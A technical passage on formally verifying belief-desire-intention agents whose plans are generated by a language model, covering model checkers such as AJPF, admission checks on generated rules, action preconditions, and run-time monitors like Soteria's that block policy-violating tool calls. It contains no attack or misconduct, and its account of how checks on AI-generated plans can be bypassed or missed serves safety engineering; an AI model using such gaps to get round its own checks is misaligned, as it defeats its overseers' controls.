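Subgoals that are acceptable separately can together exhaust a shared resource. For example, a Mars rover with 30 units of fuel can perform either of two experiments that need 20 units each, but not both. Winikoff (2011), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, observed that Jason and other agent platforms did not detect such interactions. He proposed that programmers label each step with the resources it uses and the conditions it needs. A program adds up the requirements, identifies goals whose removal would ease the shortage, and suspends as many as necessary.

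The order of subgoals can matter too. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues acknowledge that their subgoals cannot depend on one another in time. If the model proposes serving salmon at the table and cleaning the table with a sponge, the planner may schedule the cleaning after the food has arrived, because both subgoals are true at the end in either order. An agent that plans for one subgoal at a time may also reach an intermediate state from which it can no longer achieve the final goal.

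Some combinations of subgoals are dangerous in any order. Suppose the kitchen also contained bleach and vinegar, and the model proposed cleaning the sink with each. Both subgoals make sense and contribute to a clean kitchen, so a filter that examines them one at a time would keep both, but mixing the two liquids releases chlorine gas. The planner receives all the subgoals together and would find no plan if they contradicted each other, but these two don't. To reject them, it would need a fact that represents the gas, an action model in which using one liquid when the other is already in the sink releases the gas, and a constraint that forbids this.

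## Safety properties of the whole agent after a plan is added

A constraint such as `dont-disturb` applies only to the plan that a planner is assembling. The grid robot's programmer may also want assurance that the robot never discards an object it does not believe to be waste, whatever goals it adopts and whichever rules it uses. This is a whole-agent property, a statement about every possible run of the agent. Model checkers can prove such properties for BDI programs, but each proof assumes a fixed plan library.

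### How a model checker examines an agent

Testing covers a limited number of runs, so it can miss a rare fault. A model checker goes through every run the program can have in a modelled environment. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which does this for BDI programs. The programmer supplies the agent's code, a property, and a Java program that stands in for the environment. AJPF then works as follows:

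1. It runs the agent's interpreter one reasoning cycle at a time.
2. Where the next step could go several ways, for instance because a message may or may not arrive, it follows one possibility and returns later for the others.
3. After each cycle, it normally works out which statements in the property are true.
4. When it reaches a state it has seen before, it backtracks, because it has already dealt with everything that can follow.
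5. If it finds a run that violates the property, it reports that run as a counterexample. If it runs out of states without finding one, the property holds in every run.

The search can only finish if the number of states is finite.

Gwendolen is the language most closely tied to AJPF. Dennis and Farwer explain in *Gwendolen* that its interpreter records the agent's actions only to help people reason about the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still uses Gwendolen and AJPF as its example of how to verify a robot's decisions. AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, but because it runs offline, it does not slow the agent down.

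AJPF's property language can refer to an agent's beliefs (`B`), goals (`G`), intentions (`I`) and actions (`A`), and to what is perceptible in the environment (`P`). The sign □ means "always". For example, Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, checked this property of an agent that coordinates four satellites:

□ ¬B(lead, bad)

In words, the leader never believes that something bad has happened. The obvious formula for the grid robot is

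□ (A(robot, discard(box)) → B(robot, waste(box)))

or "whenever the robot's last action was to discard the box, it believes the box to be waste". Unfortunately, a robot that behaves correctly can violate this formula. `A` stays true until another action changes the environment, but a belief that comes from perception can disappear along with the box. By the end of the cycle, the robot has discarded the box and no longer believes anything about it. A safer version uses the operator R, for "release":

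B(robot, waste(box)) R ¬A(robot, discard(box))

The part after R must hold up to and including the moment when the part before it first becomes true, or forever if that never happens. The robot must therefore not discard the box before it has believed that the box is waste. This requirement is slightly too lenient, because the robot could stop believing that the box is waste and still discard it. Both formulas name the box because AJPF's formulas cannot contain variables, so the programmer needs one formula for each object in the modelled environment, and a proof covers only those objects.

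### How long a proof takes

Dennis and her colleagues tried AJPF on a program similar to the grid robot's. One robot searches a five-by-five grid for two pieces of rubbish and carries them to a second robot, which burns them. Earlier work had checked the same property of this program with Spin and an unmodified Java PathFinder (JPF).

| Checker | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
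| JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF needed about 1.4 seconds per state, while Spin processed about 5,000 states per second. Spin works on a translation of the agent program into its own modelling language. AJPF instead executes the interpreter's Java code at every step, which is slow but avoids the risk of a faulty translation.

AJPF took 5 minutes 25 seconds to check the satellite property. It took 9 minutes 22 seconds to check a version that relied on four assumptions about the satellites' replies, and it crashed when a fifth assumption was added. These measurements are more than a decade old, and current computers would be faster. But the number of states grew exponentially as Dennis and her colleagues added agents to their test programs, so faster hardware only postpones the problem.

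### Why the proof does not carry over

In the robot's hand-written library, only the `tidy` rule contains `discard(X)`. Its context is `waste(X)`, and discarding is its first step. Gwendolen's interpreter tests the context and executes the first step in the same cycle, and takes in new perceptions only afterwards. The robot therefore still believes the object is waste when it discards it, so the property holds in every run. The assurance is a little weaker in AgentSpeak, where another intention can run between the test and the step and remove the belief.

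Suppose the agent adds the discard plan, which passes both the vocabulary and effect checks, to the front of its library. The model checker finds a short counterexample in which home is to the north and a box that is not waste blocks the way. The robot adopts the goal `reach(home)`, the discard plan applies, and the robot discards the box without ever having believed it was waste.

Let Runs(*L*) be the set of runs that are possible with library *L*. A proof shows that every run in Runs(*L*) satisfies the property. Adding a rule *r* gives a new set, Runs(*L* ∪ {*r*}), which can contain runs that the checker never examined, so the proof may no longer hold. If the interpreter may choose any applicable rule, most of the old runs remain possible, so a fault that the checker found in the old library will usually still be there.

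The order of the rules also matters, because Gwendolen picks the first applicable plan by default. If the agent adds the discard plan after the moving rule, the discard plan never runs and the property still holds. The property would fail if the agent later deleted the moving rule, even though deleting a harmless rule looks safe.

*CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, presents a tool for agents written in the language Can. Its results do not depend on the order of the plans, because Can lets the interpreter choose any applicable plan. The tool first checks the program's text for errors, such as undefined actions and events that no plan handles. It then explores every execution and reports whether each task succeeds or fails in some or all of them. Programmers can also use fixed English phrases to ask whether certain beliefs eventually hold at the same time. For the robot, the programmer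 could make discarding the box add the belief `box_discarded`, then ask whether any execution leads to both `box_discarded` and `box_needed`. With the discard plan in the library, the tool would find such an execution.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples shows why checking the text is not enough. A drone analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time, and both tasks need the same memory and storage. The text contained no errors, but the exhaustive search showed that the mission could fail. It always succeeded once the programmer made the drone do the tasks one after the other. In another example, a robot patrols a building, and the time needed to construct the model rose from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours as the building grew to 20 floors. Xu and colleagues do not consider this a problem because they intend the tool for design time, but a generative agent changes its program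 after design time.

### Verifying again after each admission

The most general remedy is to run the model checker on the enlarged library before the agent may use the new plan. This covers any property the checker can express and catches faults that arise only from a combination of rules. Any counterexample could go back to the language model as feedback.

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent needs this treatment whenever its plans change. It suggests that the treatment may be unnecessary when a new action replaces a failing one, but leaves the exact conditions to future research. Cardoso and colleagues planned such a step for their Mars rover. They implemented the library repair but report no run of the model checker, and they call AJPF only a "potential route" for verification. Their definition of a valid repair covers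 only the repaired plan, so meeting it does not establish any property of the whole agent.

The main drawback of checking the whole agent is the time it takes. In Battistini's experiments, AJPF took more than 200 times as long to check the simplest satellite property as the language model took, on average, to reply. Dennis, Fisher and Webster sped up the later part of checking by having AJPF generate a graph of the program's states and passing it to Spin. Spin then took only 2 to 22 seconds, but AJPF still took 5 to 9 minutes to generate the graph. This saves time for a programmer who checks many properties of one program, but it helps a generative agent less because every new plan changes the program and AJPF has to generate the graph again.

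An agent could quarantine new plans until an offline period, such as the rover's night. Until then, it would have no plan for the goal that prompted the request, so quarantine suits proactive generation better than on-demand or reactive generation.

Someone also has to write the model of the environment. If that model never places a box in the robot's way, the checker will approve the discard plan. No search can cover every plan the language model might write, so each proof holds only until the next plan is admitted.

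### Confining generated plans

The other three remedies try to avoid repeated model checking. One is to prevent generated plans from doing anything that could affect the property. Reserving `discard` for hand-written rules, as in the vocabulary check, is a start, but it is not always enough. Suppose that the programmer had divided the `tidy` rule in two:

```
+!tidy(X) : waste(X) <- !dump(X).
+!dump(X) : true     <- discard(X).
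```

The library is still safe, because only `tidy` raises the goal `dump`, and `tidy` tests for waste first. A generated rule with the steps `!dump(X); move(Dir)` would use no forbidden action, but it would make the robot throw away an obstacle that is not waste.

The admission check therefore has to follow subgoals. It should reject a generated rule that does any of the following:

- uses `discard`
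- adds or deletes a `waste` belief
- replaces a hand-written rule
- raises a goal that can lead to `discard` without a test for `waste` on the way

The check must also trace the hand-written rules that respond to other belief changes. This requires searching only the text of the library, which should take far less time than exploring its runs.

The old proof must also cover the situations that the new plan can lead to. If the programmer verified the library in an environment where the robot never left one corner of the grid, a generated rule that only moves the robot could bring it into situations that the proof did not cover. The argument for the original `tidy` rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on the robot's location.

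This remedy rules out some useful plans, since a generated rule can then remove only obstacles that are waste. It also cannot protect a property that requires something to happen eventually, such as "the robot eventually gets home". A new rule can break this property without any dangerous action, for instance by making the robot explore forever.

### Attaching the rule to the action

The programmer can instead make `waste(X)` a condition of `discard(X)` itself. Can has a notation for this, with the condition before the arrow, followed by the beliefs that the action deletes and those it adds:

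```
discard_box : box_waste <- <{box_waste}, {box_discarded}>
```

The interpreter tests the condition each time it is about to execute the action, so whenever the robot discards the box, it believes at that moment that the box is waste. This guarantee does not depend on the contents of the plan library, so it holds whatever rules the agent adds later. The test adds almost no run-time overhead.

The programmer can keep the action model accurate by listing what each action physically requires separately from when the robot is allowed to perform it. The interpreter enforces both lists, but anyone predicting accidental damage uses only the first.

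The belief also has to be trustworthy. In Xu and colleagues' syntax for Can, plan bodies can change beliefs only through actions, so a generated plan could not add `box_waste` unless some action had that effect. AgentSpeak needs the earlier safeguard of accepting `waste(X)` only from perception.

A condition on an action can stop the agent from acting but cannot make it act. The satellite paper also describes an unmanned aircraft that should evade whenever a collision is possible. The aircraft was programmed to do this, but its radar was only 90% reliable, and the model checker PRISM calculated a 90% probability of evasion. In a more complex scenario, where the aircraft might land or change its heading instead, the probability fell to 30%. Adding a condition to the `evade` action would not have raised either probability.

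A blocked action can also leave a plan half finished. The discard plan would stop harmlessly at its first step, but if it had the robot unload its cargo first to make room for the box, the robot would be left unable to continue, with its cargo on the floor.

### Generating plans from a formal specification

The last remedy replaces the language model as the author of the plans. ATLantis, the tool that Léveillé built, generates AgentSpeak plans from goals in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). This logic describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *p* means that group A has a strategy that eventually makes *p* true. For the grid robot, a programmer could write

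⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ (intact U (home ∧ intact))

The formula means that the robot has a strategy for getting home that keeps the box intact all the way. The discard plan is not such a strategy, so a tool that works correctly would not produce it for this goal.

ATLantis passes the formula and a model of the environment to MCMAS, a model checker that returns a strategy if it finds one. ATLantis then writes the strategy as a plan. It repeats this for every combination of things the agent might know or not know, before the agent starts. Léveillé tested it on a game in which two agents must meet at a treasure on a grid of four rows and three columns and mine it together. The agent may have narrowed a row down to any non-empty set of the four values (15 possibilities) and a column to any non-empty set of three (7 possibilities). With a row and a column for each of the two agents, that makes

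15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 plans

ATLantis generated the plans in just under five minutes. Their contexts are mutually exclusive, so only one plan can apply at a time and their order does not matter. One more variable with four values would raise the number to 165,375. Léveillé has not tested the tool on larger systems.

The plans are only as good as the model, which has to be complete and deterministic. The agent cannot gain new actions or encounter new kinds of object, which removes most of the flexibility that would be the reason to use a language model. Léveillé also weakens the guarantee by counting a goal as attainable even when the right action differs between two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. A plan may therefore contain the wrong action for the actual situation. In the test game, one agent chose a move that left it where it was, although both agents eventually reached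 the treasure.

A plan can satisfy its formula and still disrupt the rest of the agent. Every ATLantis plan begins with `.drop_all_intentions`, because a change in the agent's beliefs makes its previous plan obsolete. This is sensible in a game with a single goal, but a robot with another task under way would abandon that task each time it selected one of these plans, much as it would with the `stop()` that DeepSeek wrote for the Bologna prototype.

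### Verified agents with language-model plans

As of October 2026, no paper on arXiv appears to report a model-checked BDI agent whose plans come from a language model. One reason, according to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, is that most systems that generate plans with a language model produce them as ordinary text, which is difficult to verify. The survey calls generating valid symbolic plans an open challenge.

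The Bologna prototype already generates symbolic rules, so the obstacle there is more practical. AJPF needs an interpreter for JaKtA's language that it can run. Dennis and her colleagues wrote interpreters for the agent languages GOAL and SAAPL in about two weeks and one week, respectively. Strictly speaking, a proof would then apply to the new interpreter, not to the one JaKtA normally uses.

Outside BDI, researchers have applied model checking to plans from language models, including plans that assign tasks to several robots. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that did so for realistic tasks with hundreds of actions, and it describes run-time monitoring as the most mature approach.

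The closest recent system, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), combines a check before execution with conditions on actions. A language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions for an agent that calls software tools. A program verifier, Dafny, then checks whether every call satisfies the tool's preconditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every possible execution obeys the policy. If the plan fails, the model gets the errors and tries again. While the agent runs, a monitor checks every call against the same rules and blocks any violation. The agent can then look for another path in the verified plan, which reduces the problem of half-finished plans.

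On 207 tasks with four language models, no run violated the specifications, while the best alternative system reached 93% conformance. The perfect score is mostly due to the monitor, which blocks every call that would break a specification. The plans probably contributed more to the success rate than to conformance. The success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

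*Soteria*'s rules can refer to earlier calls. One policy allows an airline agent to cancel a reservation only after a tool has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. A similar rule for the robot would allow `discard(X)` only after an inspection of `X` returned "waste". The verifier would reject the discard plan because it contains no inspection. Adding a belief would not help, because the rule requires the result of an earlier action.

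In *Soteria*, He and colleagues also store verified sub-plans for reuse. Each sub-plan has a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees, and the verifier checks larger plans using only these contracts. A BDI library could grow the same way without a complete new proof for each rule, as long as every contract also stated what the sub-plan must never do. The method would still need to be extended for agents that interleave several intentions, because it verifies one plan for one task at a time.
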